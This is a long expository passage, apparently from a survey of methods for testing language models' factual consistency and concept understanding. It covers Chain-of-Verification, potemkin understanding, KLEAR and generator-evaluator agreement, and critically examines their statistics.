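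In this method, the model being examined can see its original claim, so it may simply defend it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, measured what happens when the model cannot see its earlier text. Their method has four steps: the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the facts in it, answers those questions, and revises the draft. They tested it on biographies by Llama 65B, using FActScore, the percentage of the facts in a text that a fact-checking program finds to be supported:

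| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Questions and answers written with the draft in view | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison of each answer with the draft | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft helped, but the explicit comparison helped more. The model apparently overlooked many contradictions unless it was separately instructed to look for them. The gain came mostly from removing false statements. Judging from the averages, each biography had about nine supported facts both before and after, while the number of unsupported ones fell from about seven to between three and four.

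The researchers also found that when Llama 65B listed people of a given profession who were born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right. When they asked it about each person separately, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly. The two percentages come from different tasks, but the gap shows that a false claim in a long answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. ChatGPT, for example, included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but correctly answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born.

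The form of the question also affected accuracy. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names in the final answer were correct when the checking questions were open, compared with 19% when they were yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, studied a narrower problem, models citing books and articles that do not exist. They asked each model for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics and used a search engine to check which were real. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles. The researchers then compared direct and indirect questions as ways to detect the inventions without a search engine. For the direct method, they asked the model ten times whether the work exists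 and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect method, they asked who wrote the work in three separate sessions, then had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped.

The reasoning is like that of a detective who interviews witnesses separately, since witnesses can easily agree on a "yes" but are unlikely to invent the same details. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. For GPT-4, they did about as well as the best direct question, with AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.887. Averaging the two kinds of score worked better than using either alone for every model.

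The indirect method failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also wrongly flag a real title as invented, because a model may remember the title but not who wrote it.

### Results on newer models

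In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested questions about single claims on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. These are no longer leading models either, but most are much stronger than those in the 2023 experiments. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Another model checked the claims against Wikipedia.

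The researchers compared the questions with a simpler method. The model answers the original request ten more times, and a small program estimates how strongly each new answer implies the claim. This worked better for every model on both sets of texts:

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a new question about each claim | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
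| Look for the claim in ten new versions of the whole answer | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.72 |

Even asking the model how confident it was in each claim worked better than writing questions. For an answer with 25 claims, the questions also require 176 further calls to a language model, compared with 11 for the new versions.

The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues might not do as badly on these models, because Bouchard and colleagues changed it in important ways. They wrote one question per claim instead of six, and they split the text into smaller claims. They also compared the new answers only with each other, not with the original claim. If a model wrote "5,370 years" by mistake and then answered "5,730 years" every time, the false claim would get a perfect score. Including the original claim in the comparison would catch some of these errors.

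Checking whether a claim reappears in new versions of an answer is an imperfect way to gauge what a model knows. A fact may be missing because the model is unsure of it or because the new version covers something else. In the experiment, counting a missing fact as evidence against the claim worked better than looking only for contradictions, so omissions do help indicate whether a claim is true. But a model can know an obscure fact and still rarely mention it.

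### Why the questions are hard to write

Small claims are hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A model may give a different correct answer each time and appear to be guessing. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one right answer, but the question reveals it.

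A larger claim can avoid the problem. If the original sentence lists all five professions, the evaluator can ask what professions she held and expect the full list. In most of the comparisons, questions about whole sentences did better than questions about single claims, although sentences are harder to judge by the other methods. But a low score for a sentence does not show which of its claims is false. Farquhar and colleagues used somewhat larger claims, and they still said the main source of errors in their procedure was the difficulty of writing well-targeted questions.

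Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to write better questions by giving the task more structure. Their method, *Cross-Examiner*, tests a model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice question. A program first breaks the question and the explanation into subject-predicate-object triples, such as "Sikh person / was / handing out flyers". It then looks for four patterns among the triples, in a fixed order of priority, and a language model turns the best matches into yes-or-no questions. The program also records which answer to each question would be consistent with the explanation.

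In one example, from a set of questions that tests for social bias, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner was donating items for auction and a Sikh guest was handing out flyers about a cause. When asked who was giving, the model Flan-UL2 explained that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, and then chose the Sikh guest.

| Pattern | What it combines | Question, in short | Expected answer |
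|---|---|---|---|
| Path | A triple from the question about one of the answer options, and a triple from the explanation that starts where it ends | Does donating items imply that the Jewish guest is giving items? | Yes |
| Branch | A triple from the question and one from the explanation about the same option | Is the Sikh guest's handing out flyers the same as giving information? | Yes |
| Explanation statement | One triple from the explanation | Is donating items giving? | No |
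| Question statement | One triple from the question | Is a Sikh guest who hands out flyers giving? | Yes |

The expected answers in this example conflict. Donating items counts as giving them in the path question but not in the explanation-statement question, so a model that sensibly answered "yes" to both would get one wrong. The conflict arises because the explanation supports one guest while the final answer names the other.

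Villa and colleagues tested 20 explanations, all from Flan-UL2. Three people rated each question, which got full marks if at least two of them agreed that it was coherent, was a yes-or-no question, could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. The best version of Cross-Examiner earned full marks for 45.0% of its questions, compared with 38.3% for the best method that used only a language model. But it failed to produce a usable question or expected answer in 30.0% of attempts, compared with 6.7% for the language-model-only method.

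These percentages come from 40 attempts for Cross-Examiner and 60 for the language model alone, so the difference of 6.7 points could easily be due to chance. The language model also produced more good questions in total, 23 to 18. But a program can discard failed attempts automatically, and 64% of Cross-Examiner's remaining questions earned full marks, compared with 41% for the language model alone. Nearly half of the language model's attempts produced coherent yes-or-no questions that could not have revealed a contradiction, so an evaluator who used them without checking would count meaningless agreement.

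The study rated only the questions and did not measure how often Flan-UL2 contradicted itself. Newer models may write better questions, but Bouchard and colleagues still found many claims unsuitable when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote theirs. It is therefore worth having people rate a sample of the questions before relying on the scores.

### Claims that depend on earlier text, and errors that repeat

Many claims make no sense out of context. To turn "She won it again two years later" into a usable question, the evaluator must add who she is and what she won. Farquhar and colleagues supply this context by showing the model the earlier part of the biography. But a mistake in that part can influence all the new answers in the same way, making them agree with each other. Rewriting the question to stand alone does not fully remove the problem. For example, asking when a runner won her second Olympic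 medal still assumes that she won a first.

Semantic entropy can miss false claims that follow other false claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long answers from four small Qwen3 models and separated the first false claim in a run from those directly after it. The later ones were almost four times as numerous, but their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower, so the method was less likely to flag them. In Chakrabarti's account, the model's uncertainty rises when it makes something up and falls almost at once, because the invention is now part of the text it continues from. An evaluator who finds one doubtful claim should therefore also check the claims after it, even if their scores look good.

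Re-asking also misses self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time, and cross-examination can miss them too. In *LM vs LM*, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and repeated the number when the examiner asked. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. They suspect that such models hold sets of false beliefs that support one another.

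Some of these errors disappear when the evaluator changes the wording. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improves semantic entropy by paraphrasing the question before sampling answers and by changing how the answers are grouped. The combination detected hallucinations better than earlier methods on two standard sets of questions.

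If a model repeats an error however the question is worded, the evaluator needs an outside source to detect it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about Chain-of-Verification in engineering, where facts are specialised and often change. A model that relies only on what it has learned may confirm its own mistakes, so the paper combines self-checking with a search for relevant documents.

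## Defining a concept and then using it

Asking a model about a claim a second time shows whether it can repeat a fact, such as the half-life of carbon-14. A concept is a general rule, so a model that understands one should also be able to apply it to new cases. Mancoridis and colleagues (ICML 2025) tested this by having models define concepts and then use them. They judged the responses with outside answer keys and human graders, whereas in Explain-Query-Test the model writes its own key.

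The researchers call a model's understanding "potemkin" if the model passes a test that would prove understanding in a person but gets the concept wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to produce a rhyme in that scheme. When shown its own words, it recognised that they did not rhyme.

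### Keystone questions

No exam can cover every case of a concept, but people's misunderstandings are few and predictable, so examiners only need to ask questions that expose them. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone set" for the smallest set of questions that exposes every such misunderstanding.

In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives each relevant piece of text the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Let f₀ be the correct interpretation and H the set of all interpretations that people hold. S is a keystone set if it is as small as possible and meets this condition:

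if f is in H and f(x) = f₀(x) for every x in S, then f = f₀

A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f₀ on every question in S but differs from it elsewhere. Each case where the two differ is a potemkin.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. Some correctly take it to mean a poem whose lines have five, seven and five syllables, some think the lines have five, eight and five, and some count any poem of three lines. Suppose also that a model follows a fourth rule, which is the correct one except that the last line may have either five or six syllables.

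| Is this poem a haiku? | Correct rule | "Five, eight, five" | "Any three lines" | The model's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5-7-6 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because only people who know the correct rule reject it. The model rejects it too, but wrongly accepts the 5-7-6 poem. If some people also allowed a longer last line, examiners would have to ask about both poems, and the model would fail. Keystone questions are therefore a valid test of a model only if it misunderstands concepts in the ways people do.

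The definition doesn't allow for slips. Under the formula, a person who knows the rule for haikus but miscounts the syllables once has a wrong interpretation. Some failures in an experiment will be slips like this, and distinguishing them from misunderstandings requires repeated questions.

### The benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers graded the definitions themselves. The models then did three kinds of task:

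| Task | What the model had to do | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether something is an instance of the concept | 2,030 |
| Generate | Produce an instance that meets extra conditions | 224 |
| Edit | Change or complete an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one | 791 |

The examples for classification included lines from recent poetry competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and 40 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority judgment was used as the answer. For generation, a model might have to illustrate a literary technique with a text about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In psychology, it had to write an example that showed two biases but not a third. Some failures may therefore come from the extra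 conditions rather than from misunderstanding the concept.

The models got 94.2% of the definitions right (211 of 224). The potemkin rate is the share of later questions a model got wrong when it had defined the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

The classification figure is twice the plain error rate of about 28%. The researchers doubled it to correct for guessing, so that 1 means chance. The result equals one minus the chance-corrected accuracy described earlier: accuracy of 72.5% gives a corrected score of (0.725 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.45, and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The paper describes no doubling for the other two tasks, where a model cannot succeed half of the time by guessing. Classification therefore looks like the hardest task in the published table, although it had the lowest error rate before doubling.

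Averaging the seven models' plain error rates within each domain shows how much the results depended on the subject:

| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Models recognised most game-theory examples but usually failed to construct one that met the conditions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time. In psychology, the models wrote convincing examples but often disagreed with the experts about the Reddit posts, where the right answer may be debatable. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, and weighting the three domains equally would lower the editing error rate from 40% to about 35%.

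Models defined nearly all the concepts correctly, so the potemkin rate is almost the same as the overall error rate on these tasks. The rate shows that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, but it can't show how much a correct definition raises the chance of correct use. Measuring that would require a comparison with concepts that models defined wrongly, and there were only 13 such cases.

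### Incoherence

A model that misuses a concept may have a settled misconception, or it may apply the concept inconsistently. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether its own text was an example of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of judgments that contradicted the original request, so 1 again means chance.

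The overall score was 0.22, which means models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than a coin toss.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence and not merely from wrong understanding. Their figures support a weaker claim. The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases but failed 40% of the generation tasks, so many of the failures were probably answers the models would have accepted as correct. The comparison is rough, because the incoherence test lacked the generation tasks' extra conditions. The two measures also rank the models differently. Qwen2-VL had the highest potemkin rate in classification and generation and tied for the highest in editing, yet its incoherence score was only 0.13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the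 lowest rates in generation and editing but one of the highest incoherence scores, 0.61. Mancoridis and Hitzig later ran tests of this kind on ten models, most of them newer.

### Is the automated potemkin rate a lower bound?

The second automated test needs no human graders. The evaluator asks a model a question from the MMLU benchmark and, if the answer is right, has the model write five more questions about the same concept. The model answers each one and also writes a version of its answer with a deliberate, subtle error. It then judges each version in a separate query. A verdict counts as a potemkin if the model rejects its original answer or accepts the altered one. Across nine models, an average of 31% of verdicts were potemkins, reported as 0.62 after doubling.

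In the paper's example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and answered that they would be third cousins. This answer is correct, but Claude later rejected it.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this method gives a lower bound on the true rate. If the model rejects an answer that was meant to be right, either the answer was wrong or the rejection was, and both reveal a misunderstanding. If it accepts a wrong answer, the test misses a failure. So the true rate can only be higher. But this reasoning covers only the answers that were meant to be right:

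| The model tried to write | It actually wrote | Verdict | Counts as a potemkin? | Does it reveal a misunderstanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer | A wrong one | "Incorrect" | Yes | Yes, in the answer |
| A right answer | A right one | "Incorrect" | Yes | Usually, unless the judge was just too strict |
| A right answer | A wrong one | "Correct" | No | Yes, but the test misses it |
| A wrong answer | A wrong one | "Correct" | Yes | Perhaps, or the judge overlooked a detail |
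| A wrong answer | A right one | "Correct" | Yes | Not necessarily, since the verdict is right |

The argument fails for the last row. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and judges everything correctly, but 20 of its 100 attempts to insert an error only change the wording. The test records 20 potemkins in 200 verdicts, a plain rate of 10% and a published rate of 0.20, although no answer or verdict was wrong. Failing to insert an error is weak evidence of misunderstanding, even if a model that understands a concept well should arguably be able to write a wrong answer about it.

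The instructions add two further problems. The judge must accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, is completely correct, so it may reject a right answer for a minor flaw in the explanation. The inserted errors are also meant to be subtle, so a judge may miss them even if it knows the concept. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gives an example from a test in which models judged altered definitions. One definition of a standby component omitted the words "in a primary element", so it no longer specified where the failure had to occur. Models with reasoning accepted it, while models without reasoning read it more literally and noticed the omission. In other cases, a model mentioned the flaw in its reasoning but still accepted the definition.

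A judge that gives every answer the same verdict gets a published rate of 1, regardless of what it knows. This could partly explain the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.86), Llama 3.3 and Qwen2-VL (both 0.82), but the paper combines the two kinds of answer into one figure per model, so its results can't confirm this. Doubling also means that the published rate is not a lower bound on the share of questions a model misunderstands. If a model misunderstands 31 of 100 questions and the test catches every case, the published rate is 0.62, twice the true share.

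The test therefore doesn't give a reliable lower bound on misunderstanding. It can both overestimate and underestimate misunderstanding, and it isn't clear from the published figures which error is larger. An evaluator could make the test more informative by reporting the two kinds of answer separately and having people check a sample of the deliberately wrong ones.

### Objections to the benchmark

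The most serious objection is that no people took the test. The argument about keystones depends on a difference between people and models, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet fail to write one. They reply that the tasks are not too hard and give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. But they chose those examples for that purpose, so the examples can't show how common such mistakes are. Many people would also struggle to construct a game with three moves per player and a specified number of efficient outcomes.

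Critics also point out that students memorise definitions and standard problems without understanding them. If this is common, a definition is not a keystone, and a model that recites one and then fails to use it resembles a poorly prepared student. The formal framework still holds, because examiners could use a larger keystone set. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly note that a student may have to apply the quadratic formula several times before a teacher believes that the student understands it.

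They therefore ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. When they then tested whether it could answer ten more questions correctly, they found only modest improvement. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would do so in only 60% of attempts.

The doubling has also drawn criticism for making the failure rates look worse. The correction is standard and the paper explains it, but readers can easily mistake 0.55 for the share of wrong answers. One critic tried to undo the doubling by halving all three columns, which gives 28%, 20% and 20%, but only the classification figure needs halving. The published standard errors confirm this. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a generation failure rate of 1.00 in game theory with a standard error of zero, which is possible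 only if every answer was wrong. If the researchers had doubled that figure, half of the answers would have been right and the standard error would be well above zero.

On the benchmark, a correct definition was a poor guide to whether the seven models could use the concept. The benchmark has no human results, so it can't establish the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does. The models are also out of date.

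### Holding the knowledge fixed

A model can fail a difficult question because it lacks some of the necessary knowledge or because it can't apply what it has. Ordinary benchmarks mix the two, since questions that demand more application often demand different knowledge as well. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, tried to separate them by writing new questions that rest on the same knowledge as an existing one but are harder to apply it to. They had GPT-5.4 sort the questions in three Korean benchmarks into four levels. Their new questions, also in Korean, are all at the top two:

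| Level | What the question demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Recalling a fact | How many justices sit on Korea's Constitutional Court? |
| A1 | Applying a rule whose condition the question states | Who decides custody if divorcing parents cannot agree? |
| A2 | Working out whether a case meets a rule's condition | How can someone with large savings protect all of them? (Spread them among institutions, because each insures deposits up to a limit) |
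| A3 | Deciding which of several competing rules applies | Which historical policy fits a passage about the power of kings and ministers? |

For each source question, GPT-5.5 listed the facts and rules behind it, how they relate, and what lies outside them. It then wrote harder questions using only that list. With the list, 1.9% of the draft questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% without it. After automated checks and human review, 287 of 1,964 drafts went into the benchmark.

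Thirty source questions at level A1 had new versions at both A2 and A3. On these matched sets, none of the eight models did better at A3 than at A2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% to 81.7% and Qwen3.5 from 76.7% to 58.3%, but GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at 93.3%.

For three Korean models, Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and classify its cause. Application failures made up 37.3% of the errors at A1, 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3. As a share of all answers, they rose from about 28% at A1 to 54% at A3, calculated from the percentages and the number of questions.

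Failures of knowledge fell from about 31% of all answers to 10%, which is surprising if the required knowledge stayed the same. The new questions probably matched the originals less closely than that, since each list contained 4 to 17 facts or rules and a new question could depend on a different one from the original. The researchers had also chosen source questions that the Korean models tended to get wrong, which may have favoured questions about facts the models lacked.

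In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues supplied the knowledge by giving the models three facts from the list, written without access to the new question. With these facts, every model except Aya Expanse, an older model without a reasoning mode, answered at least 83.3% of the A2 questions correctly. The models made more errors at A3, where accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how the rules relate, such as which is the principle and which is the exception, raised A3 accuracy by another 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points.

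The remaining errors are good evidence of trouble with application, because the models had been given the facts. The corrected errors are harder to interpret, because a supplied fact can fill a gap in a model's knowledge, but it can also prompt the model to use knowledge it already had or direct it to the relevant rule. In a separate analysis of the source benchmarks, the most common failure of application was to state the correct rule but misjudge its scope, conditions or exceptions, which is close to potemkin understanding. When Kim and colleagues supplied the relevant knowledge to two of the Korean models, it corrected 76% and 79% of these errors, even though the models had already stated the rule correctly.

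A draft question entered the benchmark only if GPT-5-nano, a small model, got it wrong, and all the questions are multiple-choice. The scores therefore do not measure how often models fail on ordinary questions.

### Recognising a belief and predicting what follows from it

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel and how this affects what they do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes recognising a belief from using it to predict or judge behaviour. One of its benchmarks, SimpleToM, consists of two-sentence stories in which a character doesn't know something important. For example, a shopper might pick up a product with a hidden defect. The model must say whether the shopper knows about the defect, whether they will buy the product, and whether buying it would be reasonable.

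Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 99.4% of the questions about beliefs correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about judgment. Its overall score of 51.5% hides this difference. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%, and a score of 28.9% means the model systematically chose the wrong answer. Saxena and colleagues found that some errors across their benchmarks came from relying on the facts of the situation instead of what the character knew. In the example, a model that made this mistake would expect the shopper to avoid a defect they could not see.

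The researchers considered two explanations. The model might lack the ability to get from a belief to a prediction, or it might have the ability but fail to use it when asked in the ordinary way. They tested this by giving it several kinds of help:

| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy in predicting behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| A short round of extra training on an answered question about a similar story | 37.1% |
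| A reminder of the character's mental state | 63.2% |
| The same answered question as an example in the prompt | 66.0% |
| The reminder and the extra training | 69.7% |

The reminder accounts for most of the gain. The model already recognised nearly every belief, so the reminder probably told it little that it couldn't have worked out itself. This suggests that part of the problem was using the information at the right moment. An answered question about a similar story is weaker evidence of this, because it may reveal facts that help with the new one. Help with one task also didn't always improve another. The example in the prompt raised accuracy on behaviour but lowered accuracy on judgment from 26.2% to 14.0%.

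Even when Saxena and colleagues gave the models tables of the correct mental states, the best model scored only 42.2% on a benchmark about beliefs that change over time. The gap was at most 8.5 points on another benchmark, and it reversed for Qwen2.5-7B on the one about changing beliefs, where the model did better on the applied questions than on the recognition questions. The study covered three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

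The researchers define the gap as accuracy on recognition minus accuracy on application. This difference between averages can hide failures in individual cases. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models in a simulated market where rival sellers compete by location. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in 19% to 33% of cases, depending on the instructions, but carried it out in only one of 135. Under one set of instructions, GPT-5-mini described the correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in the same percentage, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. But its table also lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition. With 27 cases per condition, the figures are consistent with seven correct descriptions, four of which the model failed to act on, and four correct actions without a correct description. To find out whether a model can use what it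 has stated, an evaluator has to compare the statement and the action in each case.

### Knowledge that a model uses but does not state

Conversely, people speak their native language correctly without being able to state its rules, and language models can show a similar gap. Chen and Jumelet (2026) measured this gap in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, using 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other has an agreement error, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains".

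The researchers tested each model in two ways. In the direct test, they checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. In the explicit test, they showed it both sentences and asked which was correct. They call the difference in accuracy the inarticulate gap. The results below are for the largest model tested in each family, after it had been trained to follow instructions:

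| Model | Direct test | Explicit test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

Llama 3 did little better than chance when asked which sentence was correct, but it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability in almost four out of five pairs. An evaluator who relied on its explicit answers would have concluded that it knew hardly any of this grammar. Gekhman and colleagues found similar hidden knowledge of facts with a classifier that uses a model's internal states, but this test needs only the probabilities of sentences.

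The gap partly reflects the format of the explicit test. The model has to understand an instruction and reply with "1" or "2", which takes skills other than grammar. Chen and Jumelet found the gap even in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The gap also shrinks as models grow. In the seven languages with the most text online, it fell from 22.8 points in the smallest instruction-trained Gemma 3 model to 3.8 in the largest. In languages with very little text online, the gap was small at every size, but only because the models did poorly on the direct test too.

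Gemma 4's gap is negative because training lowered its direct score much more than its explicit score, not because training taught it to express more of what it knew. Before that training, it scored 85.6% on the direct test and 84.4% on the explicit one, and both scores were lower afterwards. In the example above, the base model preferred "many details remain", but the trained model preferred "many details remains".

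Choosing the correct sentence is also easier than explaining why it is correct, and Chen and Jumelet never asked the models to state a rule. They turned off the models' reasoning modes as well, which may have made the explicit test harder. To find out whether a model can state the grammar it follows, an evaluator would have to ask for the rule and let the model reason before answering.

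## Producing an example or answer and then judging it

An evaluator can also have a model judge text that it wrote itself, instead of ready-made sentences like those in the grammar tests. The evaluator first asks the model for something with a particular property, such as a valid example of a concept or an answer with a deliberate flaw. The evaluator then shows the model that text in a fresh conversation, without the original request, and asks whether it has the property. The expected verdict follows from the request, so nobody has to write an answer key.

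### Early tests of models on their own output

Tan and colleagues proposed a general version of this test in June 2024. A model is first asked to write text that meets a requirement, then answers a question about that text. The score is the share of answers that match the requirement. In one example from their word-counting task, described earlier, the model was asked for a paragraph of exactly 56 words and later counted 63 words in it.

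A mismatch like this has several possible causes:

| Actual length of the paragraph | Writing to order | Later count of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 words | Failed | Right |
| 56 words | Succeeded | Wrong |
| Any other length | Failed | Wrong |

All three cases lower the score equally, and telling them apart requires counting the words. Tan and colleagues did this and found that GPT-4 had written 8 of its 100 paragraphs to the requested length and had counted none of them correctly. Its count matched the requested length for three paragraphs, but only by coincidence, because it had written the wrong number of words and then miscounted them.

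The researchers tested seven models on seven tasks, with about 100 samples each. The table compares GPT-4 with Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model:

| Task | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Write a paragraph of a given length, then count the words | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Use a keyword a given number of times, then count its uses | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Name a celebrity born on a given date, then say whether the person was born that day | 0.71 | 0.65 |
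| Give the title and catalogue number of a scientific paper, then recall the number from the title | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Write a maths problem with a given answer, then check the answer | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Write an inequality, then judge whether it holds | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Write a program with a given output, then state the output | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Llama 2 averaged 0.41 across the tasks and GPT-4 averaged 0.31, so the scores do not rank models by ability. On the maths task, they nearly reversed the order. Llama 3 8B solved 77% of GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, but scored only 0.14 on problems it wrote itself, while Llama 2 solved 24% and scored 0.88. As in Explain-Query-Test, weaker models may write easier problems.

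The birth-date task has a different weakness. Mistral-7B had the best score, 0.92, but it accepted almost any date. When the researchers changed the date by a day, which should have changed the verdict, its verdict changed in only 4% of cases.

### Twelve tests of generator-evaluator agreement

Mancoridis and Hitzig built a larger set of such tests for *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. Their measure, generator-evaluator agreement, is how often a model judges that its own output has the property requested. The 2025 incoherence test, in which models judged their own examples of concepts, was a simpler version.

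Each test started with a question from one of five benchmarks, two general and three about medicine, finance or professional work. The model named the concept behind the question in at most three words, wrote something based on the concept or the question, and later evaluated what it had written. The study covered 491 concepts and 10 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It produced 3,951 instances, each being one model taking one test on one question.

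The twelve tests fall into three families. In the first, the model edits a multiple-choice question and then solves it. One edit makes all the original options wrong and adds "none of the above" as the correct answer. The other makes the option just before the original answer correct. In the second family, the model writes an answer with reasons that are sound, wrong or incomplete, as instructed, and then judges them. The third covers the relations between a concept and its examples, attributes and properties.

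Tests with different numbers of options need different corrections for chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" in 77% of cases. With five options, guessing would give 20%, so the corrected score is

(0.77 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.71

The same 77% on a yes-or-no test would give only 0.54. The average corrected scores for the ten yes-or-no tests were:

| Family | What the model has to write | Agreement |
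|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A right answer with sound reasoning | 0.66 |
| Reasons | A right answer with wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| Reasons | A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
| Reasons | A right answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |
| Relations | A valid example | 0.89 |
| Relations | An invalid example | 0.67 |
| Relations | An example and attributes that it has | 0.78 |
| Relations | An example and attributes, at least one of which it lacks | 0.91 |
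| Relations | A list of examples | 0.60 |
| Relations | A list of properties that the concept reliably has | 0.77 |

In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line of a soccer pitch as an example and listed among its attributes that it is clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. It later answered that the example did not have all of the listed attributes. As with the 56-word paragraph, the disagreement does not show which step was wrong. The line may well lack one of those attributes, which would make the later answer correct.

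The verdicts were fairly stable. Across 200 instances run five times each, an average of 92% of runs matched their instance's most common outcome. But each model took each test only about 33 times, so individual models' scores are imprecise. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.13 on "none of the above" with a standard error of 0.16, which is compatible with guessing.

Exclusions also affect the scores. The researchers dropped an instance if the model found no single concept behind the question, answered the original multiple-choice question wrongly, or refused to write the flawed reasoning. These rules prevent some meaningless comparisons, but they remove different questions for different models. Models may also give different names to the same concept, or give a single label to a question that involves several concepts. Mancoridis and Hitzig list these problems among the study's limitations.

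### The tendency to say yes

In all ten yes-or-no tests, the consistent reply is "yes", even when the model had to write something invalid, because the later question is whether the text is an invalid example. A model that always said "yes" would therefore get a perfect score on ten of the twelve tests. Chance correction does not solve this, since it assumes that a model with no understanding says "yes" half the time.

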